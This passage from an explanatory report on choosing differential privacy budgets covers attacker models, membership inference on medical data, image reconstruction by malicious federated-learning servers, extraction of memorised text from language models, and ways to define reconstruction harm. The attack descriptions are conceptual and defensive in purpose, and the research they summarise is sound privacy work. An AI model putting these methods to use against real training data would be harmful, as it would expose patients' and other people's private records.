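Some methods let a developer prove guarantees for several units at once, as in Desfontaines's example. A patient with one hospital visit can then use the figure of 7, and someone worried about a single diagnosis can use the figure of 2. A patient with three visits who wants to hide having been in hospital at all needs the figure of 21.

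## Specifying the attacker

Even with a sensible privacy unit, the real risk at a given ε depends on who attacks the model and what they can do. The developer reports the same ε for an engineer who watches every training update and for a member of the public who can only send the finished model an X-ray and read its diagnosis, but the engineer has far more information to use in an attack.

Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, classify attacks by what the attacker knows, can see and wants. For a trained model, these are the main capabilities to settle:

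| Capability | Strong attacker | Weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the other training records | Has every record except the target's | Knows only what the population is like |
| View of the training | Sees every intermediate update | Sees only the finished model |
| Access to the finished model | Has its weights | Can only send queries and read the answers |
| Influence over the training | Inserts records or alters the model | Has none |
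| Possession of the target record | Has all of it and wants to know whether the developer used it | Has part of it, or nothing |

Real attackers differ in what they can see and control. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but few of those people saw its training. A chatbot's users see only its answers. The operator of a federated learning server sees the devices' updates and usually chooses the model, but doesn't hold the devices' data.

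Cummings and colleagues found that recent work on reconstruction had focused on attackers who know every record except one, because limits on what they can reconstruct follow directly from the definition of differential privacy. Researchers had paid less attention to attackers who know little about the dataset and try to recover many records at once, although attacks on census tables are of this kind.

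### Why differential privacy assumes the strongest attacker

The definition of differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that an attacker designed. It therefore covers an attacker who knows, or even wrote, all the other records. The standard accounting for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees each noisy update. It sets no conditions on the model's architecture, because clipping limits an example's influence whatever its gradient is.

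*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attacker knows everything except the random noise and which of the two neighbouring datasets the developer used. If the privacy accounting counts random sampling as protection, the attacker must also not know which batches contained the target. Training must also apply the clipping and noise throughout.

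A limit that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against every weaker one, so the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will know in future. A hospital that keeps its records secret today may lose them in a breach next year, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) adds that assuming the strongest attacker makes the guarantee independent of the dataset and lets people compare different methods. The drawback is that the developer adds enough noise to protect against an attacker hardly anyone expects to meet.

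### When membership is the secret

Whether membership inference would hurt anyone depends on how people got into the training data. In the earlier example of a model trained on an HIV clinic's patients, membership reveals the diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points to an existing model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Learning that someone was in its training data reveals that they have cancer.

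In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released a differentially private dataset of births from the national birth registry. Anyone who knows that a woman gave birth in Israel in the period covered can already assume that the registry includes her, so the sensitive part is what her record contains.

An attacker who has a patient's X-ray may not know that the patient attended a particular clinic. Membership inference could reveal this, although it is usually dismissed because it requires some of the target's data, which seems to leave the attacker little to learn. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, a study of chest X-rays, suggests several ways an attacker could get the image, including a stolen CD, an accidental release by a radiology department and a breach at a health insurer. The attacker may not need the full record. With emergency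 department data, Knolle and colleagues found that age, sex, main complaints and vital signs were enough to expose some patients.

Their attacker is otherwise weak. It sends the target's record to the finished model and reads how confident the prediction is, because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. To measure the risk to each person, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients in each of seven medical datasets. They scored each record by the chance that a model trained with that record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attack separates the two kinds of model perfectly.

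On average across records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients had scores close to 1. On a collection of skin photographs, the share with scores of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest network to one in ten with a large one. Rare cases and small groups were often the most exposed. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common among the most vulnerable 1% of records than in the dataset as a whole.

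Training with differential privacy lowered these scores, and smaller values of ε lowered them further. At ε = 1 per record, some patients' scores still exceeded the limit for a single record, which can happen because many patients had contributed several records. These results matter for any argument that realistic attackers justify a large budget, because an attacker who can only query a model is realistic and can still succeed at membership inference.

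### Three attackers and three medical datasets

Where membership in the training data is not sensitive, the main worry is that someone could recover the record itself. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) compared three attackers to find out how much privacy noise a hospital needs to prevent that.

- **The worst-case attacker** has the target image, unlimited computing power and control over the model and its training settings. Success means matching the trained model to the right image in the database.
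- **The relaxed attacker** is almost as strong but doesn't have the target image. The analysis assumes a reconstruction algorithm that either returns the image perfectly or fails, so the attacker only has to decide whether a returned image is genuine.
- **The realistic attacker** is a malicious server in federated learning. It knows the size of the images but nothing about their content. It chooses the model and the settings, and the participating hospitals follow its instructions without checking.

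For the first two attackers, Ziller and colleagues calculated theoretical upper limits on success. For the third, they ran an attack in which the server adds layers whose gradients contain a copy of the input and sets the batch size to one so that images don't overlap. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

The main example is HAM10000, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model predicted whether each lesion needed immediate treatment, as 1,954 did. Because the classes are uneven, the score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for random predictions and 100% for perfect ones. In all these experiments δ was 8 × 10⁻⁷.

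| ε | Model's score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No differential privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 20, with the same model and the same noise, the limit falls from 22.3% to 0.78% when the attacker does not have the target image. At ε = 10⁹, the model performs as well as one trained without privacy (the small difference is not statistically significant), and the realistic attack still recovers nothing.

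Of the other two datasets, RadImageNet is much larger, with over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images and 165 possible findings. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model has to outline the liver and any tumours. The model's Dice score measures how much its outline overlaps with the correct one.

| Dataset | ε | Model's score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
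| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | None | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver (liver / tumour) | 1 | 42.8% / 1.0% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.7% / 3.0% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | 79.1% / 5.6% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 91.2% / 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
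| | None | 91.6% / 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same ε therefore carries very different risks for different datasets. At ε = 8, the worst-case limit is 0.04% for the large dataset and almost 18% for the small one. The model trained on the small dataset also loses more accuracy. At ε = 20, it can outline a liver reasonably well but is useless for tumours.

All of these figures match the team's earlier preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023). In both versions, the worst-case limit for RadImageNet at ε = 32 is about 15% in the text but 13.18% in the table. The guarantees apply to single images. Some RadImageNet patients contributed several images, and the dataset doesn't record which patients did, so the protection per patient may be weaker.

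### Is it negligent to train without differential privacy?

Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is "negligent" to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy. In their experiments, adding very little noise stopped an attack that otherwise recovered nearly every image, while barely reducing accuracy.

Ziller and colleagues showed that one attack failed, but a better attack might succeed. The formal guarantee does not rule this out. At ε = 10⁹, it allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor with more than 434 million digits, and both theoretical limits are 100%. Cyffers, who defends large budgets in other respects, warns that privacy measurements based only on known attacks are unlikely to stay valid as machine learning develops. Ziller and colleagues also say that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits, and that nobody should treat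 their results as permission to use arbitrarily large budgets.

Schwethelm and colleagues soon improved on this kind of attack. Under DP-SGD, a malicious server can obtain a dimmed copy of a training image covered in random noise. They passed such copies through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Using information about what images generally look like made the reconstructions much better, and the size of the improvement depended on how closely the generator's training images resembled the target. Removing noise is post-processing, so it cannot weaken a proven limit. But it can let an attack succeed where an earlier one had a measured success rate of 0%, because that rate applies only to the attack tested.

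The attack is also easier to prevent than the word "negligent" suggests. Ziller and colleagues note that any participant who ran a simple check would notice the altered model. When the server could change the architecture but had to use the real batch size of 3,328, it recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images, even without privacy noise. Hospitals that inspect the model they are training, or train it on their own computers, already have considerable protection against this attacker.

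Ziller and colleagues have good replies. The 100% limits describe attackers who already have the target image or a perfect reconstruction algorithm. They show that the theory rules nothing out at ε = 10⁹, not that anyone could recover a picture. The choice is also between a little noise and none. At any single training step, the noisy update is the exact update after clipping and added noise, so it cannot reveal more than the exact one.

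*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 that also give some independent support for very large budgets. In those experiments, differentially private training with budgets well above 1,000 could outperform other, unproven defences against membership attacks.

The medical study is convincing evidence that a little noise is better than none when hospitals train a model through a server they cannot fully trust. It doesn't establish that ε = 10⁹ is safe, or that every developer who omits the noise is negligent. On the skin and liver data, it measured accuracy at ε = 20 and then at 10⁹, with nothing in between, so a budget much smaller than 10⁹ might have given the same accuracy. The reconstruction attack does start to work at larger budgets, and at ε = 10¹⁵ it recovered 39% of the liver scans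 with an error of at most 10%.

### Proving limits for particular attackers

A stronger defence of large budgets would prove what a given attacker cannot do. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, did this for a malicious server that controls the model but knows nothing about the content of the data. The server makes the gradient equal to the training record, so the best it can get from one step of DP-SGD is a scaled copy with Gaussian noise. The expected correlation between this copy and the original is at most

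1 / √(1 + Nσ²)

where N is the number of values in the record, such as pixels, and σ is the noise multiplier. With 1,000 values and σ = 1, the correlation is at most about 3%. In the same setting, a worst-case attacker who has to pick the target out of ten equally likely candidates can succeed up to 38.9% of the time.

These limits rise quickly with repeated access, because averaging several noisy copies of the same record cancels some of the noise. With ten copies, the limits are 10% for the correlation and 97% for picking the right candidate. With 100,000 copies, the correlation can reach 99.5%. Ziller, Riess and colleagues admit that their limits may be too optimistic when attackers have similar images to learn from, and they recommend always reporting the worst-case limits as well.

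Cummings and colleagues relaxed a different assumption. They proved limits for an attacker who knows what the population looks like but none of the records, and showed that protecting against this attacker is a strictly weaker requirement than protecting against one who knows the rest of the dataset.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues kept the well-informed attacker, who has every record except the target's, but set the harder goal of reconstructing the missing record. They measured the budget in zCDP, written ρ. At large values, ρ and ε are nearly the same. They proved that reconstruction is impossible while ρ is small compared with the uncertainty about the target, which for many kinds of data is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions, d. For a record whose values are independent and follow a normal distribution, their limit simplifies to

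average error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

where an error of 1 is what the attacker would get by guessing zero for every value. If ρ is a tenth of d, the error is at least 0.82, so the attacker has learned little. If ρ equals d, the limit falls to 0.14, and it soon becomes negligible.

They also showed that an attack becomes possible beyond this point, at least for linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters. At the best-fitting parameters, the influences of all the training records and of the penalty on large parameters cancel out. An attacker who knows every record but one can therefore add up the known influences to find the direction of the missing record. When ρ is much larger than d, the privacy noise is too small to hide that direction. Experiments on small photographs of elephants and pandas showed the same transition.

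A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so the transition would come at an ε of roughly 13,000 (for δ = 10⁻⁵). This supports the view that budgets far above 10 can prevent reconstruction of images. But developers can't set the budget by counting pixels, because real images are partly predictable. If they vary in only s independent ways, and the attacker knows which, the transition moves down to about ρ = s.

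The result doesn't support ε = 10⁹, which is far above the number of values in any ordinary medical photograph. It also doesn't show that the skin lesion models were exposed. Those models were neural networks, the server in that study didn't have the other records, and the accounting may have greatly overstated the real leakage.

Swanberg and colleagues derived a more general limit that needs only ε and the attacker's baseline success, p. Under pure differential privacy, the chance of success after seeing the model is at most

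e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

Here ε must bound the effect of replacing one record with another. If p is one half, the formula gives the 73% limit for membership inference at ε = 1. If the attacker starts with a one-in-a-billion chance, even ε = 10 raises it to only about 1 in 45,000. The formula applies to both exact and approximate reconstruction, and to attacks on many people at once if each target has their own p. With a nonzero δ, the limit needs a small extra term that grows with the number of targets.

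### Extracting text from language models

Language models produce text, so even an attacker who can only send queries may be able to obtain training data directly. Such attacks now work on more than small research models. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work that recovered full training records from commercial language models, including ones whose developers had trained them to behave safely. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite a 2026 study that extracted memorised pieces of copyrighted books from models with public weights. Membership inference helps in these attacks because it lets the attacker separate genuine training text from plausible inventions.

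These results show that memorised text can be recovered from some released models, but they don't show how often any particular person's text can be recovered. They also concern models in general use, few of which were trained with differential privacy. VaultGemma, one of the exceptions, showed no detectable memorisation in Google's test.

A successful extraction doesn't always mean that a model has leaked one person's record. As Swanberg and colleagues explain, a model may infer a missing detail from the surrounding text, or from similar text elsewhere in its training data. Some secrets are also easy to guess, such as the password 123456789, which has turned up about 43 million times in known data breaches.

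They used their limit to work out how much protection different secrets need. For each secret, they measured how much of the gap between the attacker's baseline success and certainty the model could close. They then looked for the largest ε that keeps this gain to 5% for even the most exposed secret, at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Secret | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron email, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
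| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | 0.25 |

Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% threshold is arbitrary, but the contrast between the rows matters. Researchers often test language models by planting random numbers in the training data and trying to extract them. A model at ε = 10 would pass that test easily, but the limit at that ε would still allow an attacker almost complete success against the most common password or the most predictable name. The risk also varies widely among passwords. At ε = 1, the attacker's possible gain is 24% for the most popular password and far below 5% for a typical one.

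Swanberg and colleagues compared the limit with an actual attack by fine-tuning GPT-2 with differential privacy on 100 artificial secrets, each with ten possible values. The attacker could use the finished model and knew how common each value was. At ε = 1 and ε = 100, the attack did almost as well as the best possible attack on an idealised version of the noise. At ε = 10 it did much worse than that best attack, especially when some values were much more common than others. One likely reason is that the limit covers everything revealed during training, while this attacker saw only the final weights and would miss anything the model had learned early and later lost.

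Swanberg and colleagues warn against treating that shortfall as a general excuse to choose a larger ε, because their limits depend on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the targets' secrets are independent of each other. Office email often breaks that assumption, since the same name can appear in messages from dozens of colleagues.

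## Deciding which reconstructions count as harm

Most reconstructions are only partly right, so anyone who claims that an attack succeeded, or that a model prevents one, needs a way to measure the error and a threshold below which the reconstruction counts as harm. A formal guarantee called reconstruction robustness limits the probability that an attacker recovers a record to within a chosen error. Whoever uses it must specify the error measure, the threshold and what the attacker already knows.

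Schwethelm and colleagues point out that these choices are difficult. The version used in practice avoids them by giving the attacker a list of candidates that includes the target and counting only an exact match as success. The worst-case limits for medical images in the previous section are of this kind, so they leave out reconstructions that are incomplete but still harmful.

The right measure depends on the secret. If an attacker recovers a 16-digit payment card number with one digit wrong, a shop would decline it, because the last digit is a checksum that catches any single wrong digit. But only 16 single-digit corrections pass the check, one for each position, and an attacker can try them all. With two wrong digits there are about a thousand possibilities, and the bank would probably block the attempts before the attacker found the right one. So a reconstructed card number counts as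 harm if it has no more than about one wrong digit.

Counting wrong characters is a poor way to judge whether a reconstruction reveals a diagnosis. If a clinic's note reads "HIV positive since 2019" and a model produces "she has lived with the virus for years", the output discloses the diagnosis even though it shares hardly any words with the note. An output of "HIV negative since 2019" would differ from the note by only one word but get the diagnosis wrong.

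Pixel error is also an unreliable measure of harm for images. Blurring a face changes nearly every pixel, yet a colleague may still recognise the person. Chest X-rays look much alike, so an attacker who always returns an average one can get a low pixel error for most patients without learning anything about them. Even if a radiologist can't recognise a patient from a reconstructed X-ray, software may be able to match it to the patient using details that people overlook.

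### Similarity scores and human judgement

Researchers usually score reconstructed images automatically. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, and PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. SSIM (structural similarity), which Ziller and colleagues used with a threshold of 80%, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the reconstruction and the original. FID compares two sets of images instead of matching each reconstruction with its original.

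In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested whether these scores match human judgments. They trained 14 classifiers on each of five image datasets and attacked each classifier by reconstructing images from its gradients. Annotators judged 600 reconstructions per classifier for CIFAR-100, 700 for Caltech-101 and 100 for each of the other three datasets.

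Five annotators judged each reconstruction independently, and the majority decided. For everyday objects, they chose a category from a list of about 20 or answered "none". Faces and dog breeds are harder to name, so the annotators saw the original beside the reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Sun and colleagues mixed in mismatched pairs to reduce bias.

They then ranked the 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, first according to the annotators and then by each score. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, ignoring its sign. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. At 0.5, the score and the annotators agree on which classifier leaks more in about three out of four pairs.

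| Score | CIFAR-100 (objects) | Caltech-101 (objects) | Imagenette (objects) | CelebA (faces) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Mean squared error | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| SSIM | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| LPIPS | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| FID | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| SemSim | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

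No standard score did well everywhere. FID agreed with people best on CIFAR-100 but was little better than a coin toss on faces. A developer who relied on one of these scores to choose the safer of two models would often choose the one whose reconstructions people recognise more easily. (The values for mean squared error on Caltech-101, Imagenette and CelebA are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.)

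Sun and colleagues' own score, SemSim, uses a network they trained on the annotators' verdicts to place an original image close to its recognisable reconstructions and far from the unrecognisable ones. For each dataset in the table, they trained the network only on the other four. SemSim needs human labels, but 50 labelled originals, each with 14 reconstructions, were enough for it to beat PSNR and FID on CIFAR-100.

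The annotators answered a narrower question than whether a reconstruction does harm, since recognising a laptop in a blurred picture harms nobody. The face test is more relevant, but the annotators could compare the reconstruction with the original, which an attacker can't do. A friend, however, may recognise someone from much less detail. The researchers also didn't ask the people in the pictures what they would mind. Sun and colleagues accept that leakage comes in degrees and that its definition depends on the task. If a model counts objects in a scene, for instance, the number of objects may be the information that needs protecting.

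### Traits that survive when the picture does not

Schwethelm and colleagues also saw no clear general definition of leaked private information, so they counted only a full reconstruction as success. Their own images show how much this criterion leaves out. They used a diffusion model to clean up training images obscured by privacy noise, varying the signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher ratio means weaker privacy.

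At a ratio of about 20, the reconstructions began to differ from the originals but still shared traits such as the type of object, the main colours or a person's gender. At 5 and below, they were unrelated to the originals. In one example, hair colour stayed correct down to a ratio of 20 and gender down to 5. Between those two ratios, an attacker fails by the strict definition but still learns something about the person.

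An attacker who has never seen the original can't tell directly which details the diffusion model invented. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest running the model several times on the same noisy image and trusting the details that recur. They ran it five times for each of 5,000 images per dataset, and the similarity among the five results was a good estimate of their similarity to the original.

The attack works best when the diffusion model was trained on images like the target. A hospital therefore has to consider what similar images an attacker could obtain, and there are large public collections of chest X-rays.

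### Measuring error in chosen features

In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) prove a limit on how accurately an attacker can reconstruct whichever aspect of a record the analyst wants to protect. The analyst chooses a function Ψ (psi) that turns each record into m numbers. These can be all the pixels of an image, one region, a coarse version of the whole image, a single attribute or the features that LPIPS uses. The attacker guesses the m numbers, and the error is the squared distance between the guess and the true values.

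Their attacker sees every noisy update during training, has all the other training records and knows exactly how records vary across the population. The limit on this attacker depends on two quantities:

- **The leakage, γ (gamma),** is the average amount of information, in bits, that training reveals about one record to someone who has all the others. For DP-SGD, a developer can calculate an upper limit on it before training from the sampling probability, the noise multiplier and the number of steps.
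- **The entropy, h,** measures how unpredictable the chosen features are across the population. Bourne and Allison estimate a safe lower limit for it from a sample of similar records.

Whatever the attacker computes from the training run can contain at most γ bits about the record. Information theory gives the smallest average error that anyone can achieve with that many bits. For every possible attack,

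average squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) × 2^(2(h − γ)/m) − ms²

Pixels take only whole-number values, but the formula needs continuous ones, so the analysis adds a little hypothetical noise of standard deviation s to each feature. The last term subtracts the effect of that noise. If the right-hand side is negative, the limit is zero.

The attacker must make large errors when the features vary a lot and training reveals little about them. If the analyst protects a single number (m = 1), each extra bit of leakage halves the typical error that the first term guarantees.

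Squared errors are hard to compare between pixels and other features. Bourne and Allison therefore divide by the error of the best guess without the model, which is the population average of every feature:

R = √(average squared error of the attack / average squared error of the best guess without the model)

R is 0 when every reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the attacker does no better than someone who always guesses the average face.

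Nobody can estimate the joint entropy of thousands of pixel values from a limited sample of photographs, so Bourne and Allison mix the features, split them into blocks of at most 32 numbers, and assume that the entire leakage applies to each block. This assumption is safe but overcautious, and it accounts for much of the gap between their limit and what attacks achieve.

They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 64 × 64 pixel images and a model that predicts whether the person is labelled male. Each limit in the table holds with 95% confidence.

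| ε | Accuracy | Most leakage per photograph | Smallest R, pixels | Smallest R, LPIPS features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 0.05 bits | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 95.7% | 1.8 bits | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 96.1% | 5.1 bits | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 96.7% | 13.3 bits | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 96.3% | 33.2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| No differential privacy | 97.1% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 16, the model is one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary one, and even this attacker's typical error is at least half the error from guessing the average face. At ε = 64, the theorem guarantees nothing, but an attack might still fail. When Bourne and Allison attacked a deliberately vulnerable model with a leakage of 8 bits, R was 0.77 for pixels, about twice the guaranteed 0.37.

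The same ε also allows different amounts of leakage. At ε = 16, the limit on leakage is 5.1 bits for CelebA but 6.0 bits for ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, because the ImageNette model trained for fewer steps and used a larger share of its data in each step.

The LPIPS column is poor evidence that faces are unrecognisable, because Sun and colleagues found that on CelebA, LPIPS agreed with people less well than plain pixel error did. The theorem allows any Ψ that the analyst fixes independently of the protected data and the training run, including a trained network. SemSim is also a distance between features, so an analyst could use its network as Ψ and get a limit that matches human recognition more closely.

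Defining harm as the reconstruction of all the pixels can hide the leak of a simple trait. A yes-or-no trait that half the population has carries exactly one bit of information, so the leakage limit of 1.8 bits at ε = 8 doesn't stop an attacker from learning it for everyone, even though R for pixels stays at 0.70 or more. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.05 bits, and the attacker can name the trait correctly at most about 63% of the time. If revealing the trait would cause the harm, the analyst should protect the trait directly.

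The theorem also assumes that the records are independent. Having family members or repeat patients in the data can violate this assumption, as can preparation steps that use the whole dataset, such as removing near-duplicates. Every training run that the attacker can observe adds to γ, including runs done only to test settings.

### What an average can hide

Bourne and Allison's limit applies to the average over the population. If an attacker reconstructed one person in a hundred perfectly and learned nothing about the other 99, R would still be 0.995.

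Their own attacks show how much individuals differ. They attacked 100 images each from CelebA and a dataset of handwritten digits. With a leakage of at most 0.72 bits, between 9% and 40% of the targets had an error below the limit on the average error, compared with at most 3% at 8 bits.

More people fall below the error limit when the model leaks less, probably because some faces are close to the average face, so guessing the average already gives a low error for them. A low error for one person is therefore weak evidence of a leak. A better test compares each person's error with the error the attacker would have made for that person without the model.

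In Knolle and colleagues' medical study, the average attack barely beat guessing, but a few patients were highly exposed. A developer who reports an average error should therefore also report results for the most exposed 1% of people and for each relevant group. When only a near-exact copy does harm, as with card numbers, Bourne and Allison themselves recommend a limit on an attack's probability of success instead of an average.

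### The same record in different settings

Even a perfect reconstruction can be harmless. If an employer already shows someone's portrait on its website, recovering that portrait from a model trained on staff photographs would tell an attacker nothing new. But if the same portrait came from a clinic's model for detecting alcohol dependence, even a blurred version would be enough to damage the person's career.

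The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed it partly to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where the watchers collect facts that any passer-by could see. On this theory, privacy is not secrecy. It means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement by five facts, all of which can affect whether it is appropriate:

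| | Referral to a specialist | Reconstruction from a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | A patient | The same patient |
| What it is | A photograph of a mole | The same photograph |
| Who sends it | The family doctor | The hospital that published the model |
| Who receives it | A dermatologist | Anyone who downloads the model |
| On what terms | The patient asked for a second opinion | None that the patient agreed to |

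Information that was already public can also do harm in a new place. Cyffers gives the example of an inventor who has to publish contact details in a patent, but may feel wronged if a language model memorises them and they turn up in targeted advertising. In Cyffers's view, no privacy score can capture all five of Nissenbaum's facts.

Harmless facts can become harmful in combination too. Nissenbaum retells a story about a party guest who hears a priest say that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another guest then mentions being the first person to confess to that priest. A listener needs both remarks to identify the murderer. Likewise, a partial reconstruction may be enough to cause harm if the attacker already has the rest of the information.

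Some evidence suggests that ordinary people think in these terms. Nissenbaum cites two large experiments in which participants judged short descriptions of how someone used information. Their judgements took account of all five facts, and when a description left one out, different people interpreted it differently. The participants were judging ordinary uses of information, not reconstructions from a model, so the experiments can't supply an error threshold. But they suggest that asking patients whether they would mind "a leak of their photograph" is too vague. The question has to specify who would get the photograph and on what terms.

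*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) adds a sixth fact, the technical protection that the information receives on the way, such as differential privacy with a stated ε. In its US census example, the law requires population counts for drawing electoral districts and forbids publications that identify anyone, so ε can be neither 0 nor unlimited. The paper leaves the choice of a value between these extremes to future work. For database queries, *PIMENTO* (2026) turns written norms into rules about which data a query may use, then applies differential privacy to the answer.

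### Inferences that do not depend on taking part

Some harms would happen even if nobody had ever used the person's data, as with the insurer and the smokers in the earlier example. Suppose a model predicts from age, postcode and prescriptions whether someone has a certain illness. An attacker who uses it on a patient whose record was in the training data has an 80% chance of being right. If the model had been trained without that patient's record, the chance would be 78%. Only the difference of two percentage points is a leak of the patient's own record.

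This comparison has to use a second model. Bourne and Allison's baseline suits an attacker who already knows the population well. An attacker who doesn't may learn from the model what typical patients look like, and then guess better even about people who were not in the data. This improvement would look like reconstruction if it were measured against what the attacker could guess before seeing the model.

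The other 78 points may do more damage than the two, including to people who have never been to the hospital. Benthall and Cummings note that legal scholars have developed ideas of group and relational privacy to address this problem, because one person's data can support inferences about others who resemble them. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original facts are enough to govern what someone infers from them. For example, a patient who tells a pharmacist about a prescription has not agreed to let an insurer use it to estimate their illness.

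Adding more noise is a poor way to prevent such inferences, because a useful model has to learn general patterns. The hospital would do better to restrict who can query the model, forbid certain uses by contract or not train it. It should list these harms separately, so that nobody expects ε to prevent them.

### Writing down the harm before training

Developers should define harm before they test a model, because otherwise they can always pick a definition under which the model looks safe. Bourne and Allison's theorem includes a formal version of this rule, which requires the analyst to choose Ψ without using the protected data. For example, a hospital that wants to publish a model trained on photographs of skin could proceed as follows.

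1. **Security staff list the possible attackers.** For each one, they fill in Nissenbaum's five facts and note what the attacker probably has already, such as similar public images or a list of patients.
2. **Patients say what they would object to.** Many people don't understand how differential privacy works, as Benthall and Cummings point out, so a question about ε would be useless. The hospital can instead show pictures like Schwethelm and colleagues', made from volunteers' photographs at several noise levels, and ask who should never receive each one.
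3. **Clinicians say what an expert could read from an incomplete image.** A blurred patch of skin may mean nothing to a patient but reveal a specific disease to a dermatologist.
4. **The group writes an entry for each harm.** It names the secret, the error measure, the threshold, the comparison without the person's data, and the groups for which the hospital will report results separately.
5. **The hospital dates the document before training starts.** If anyone changes it later, they record the reason.

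The entries could look like this, with examples from other kinds of data as well:

| Secret | Error measure | Harm begins when | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card number | Number of wrong digits | At most one digit is wrong | Security staff |
| Diagnosis in a note | Whether a clinician would record the same condition from both texts | The condition matches | Clinicians and patients |
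| Patient's face | How often people pick the right person from a line-up | They succeed more often than with a model trained without that patient | Patients |
| Chest X-ray | Whether software links it to the right patient, or a radiologist sees the same disease | Either happens more often than with a model trained without that patient | Radiologists and security staff |

These groups will sometimes disagree. The hospital can first calculate how much noise each proposed threshold would require. If the strictest one reduces accuracy only slightly, the hospital can adopt it and settle the disagreement. Otherwise it needs a way to weigh the loss of accuracy, and Nissenbaum's theory provides three tests for judging a new practice: whose interests the practice serves or damages, whether it respects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it helps fulfill the purpose of the setting.

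People often overlook the third test. If patients fear that their photographs will leak, some will avoid the doctor, and their health will suffer. But noise that makes the model miss cancers would also harm patients. The purpose of health care is therefore a reason both for and against adding noise, and the hospital has to estimate both effects.

A simple vote would be a bad way to decide which reconstructions count as harm. Most patients may not care if an attacker learns their gender from a reconstruction, because everyone they meet already knows it. But the same leak from an old photograph could be serious for a transgender patient whose colleagues don't know their history. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that privacy norms can describe what people usually expect, state what is morally right, or do both. A survey can establish what people expect, but not what is morally right.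 When a minority faces a much larger harm, the hospital should set the threshold for that group or explain in writing why it did not.

Someone outside the team that builds the model should make the final decision, because that team has an interest in accuracy. An ethics committee with patient members would suit this role. The committee should also set a date to review its decision, because norms about information keep changing, as *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) emphasises. A new definition can help only with the hospital's next model, so if the committee finds it hard to choose between two thresholds, it should start with the stricter one.

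## Converting the guarantee into a probability of harm

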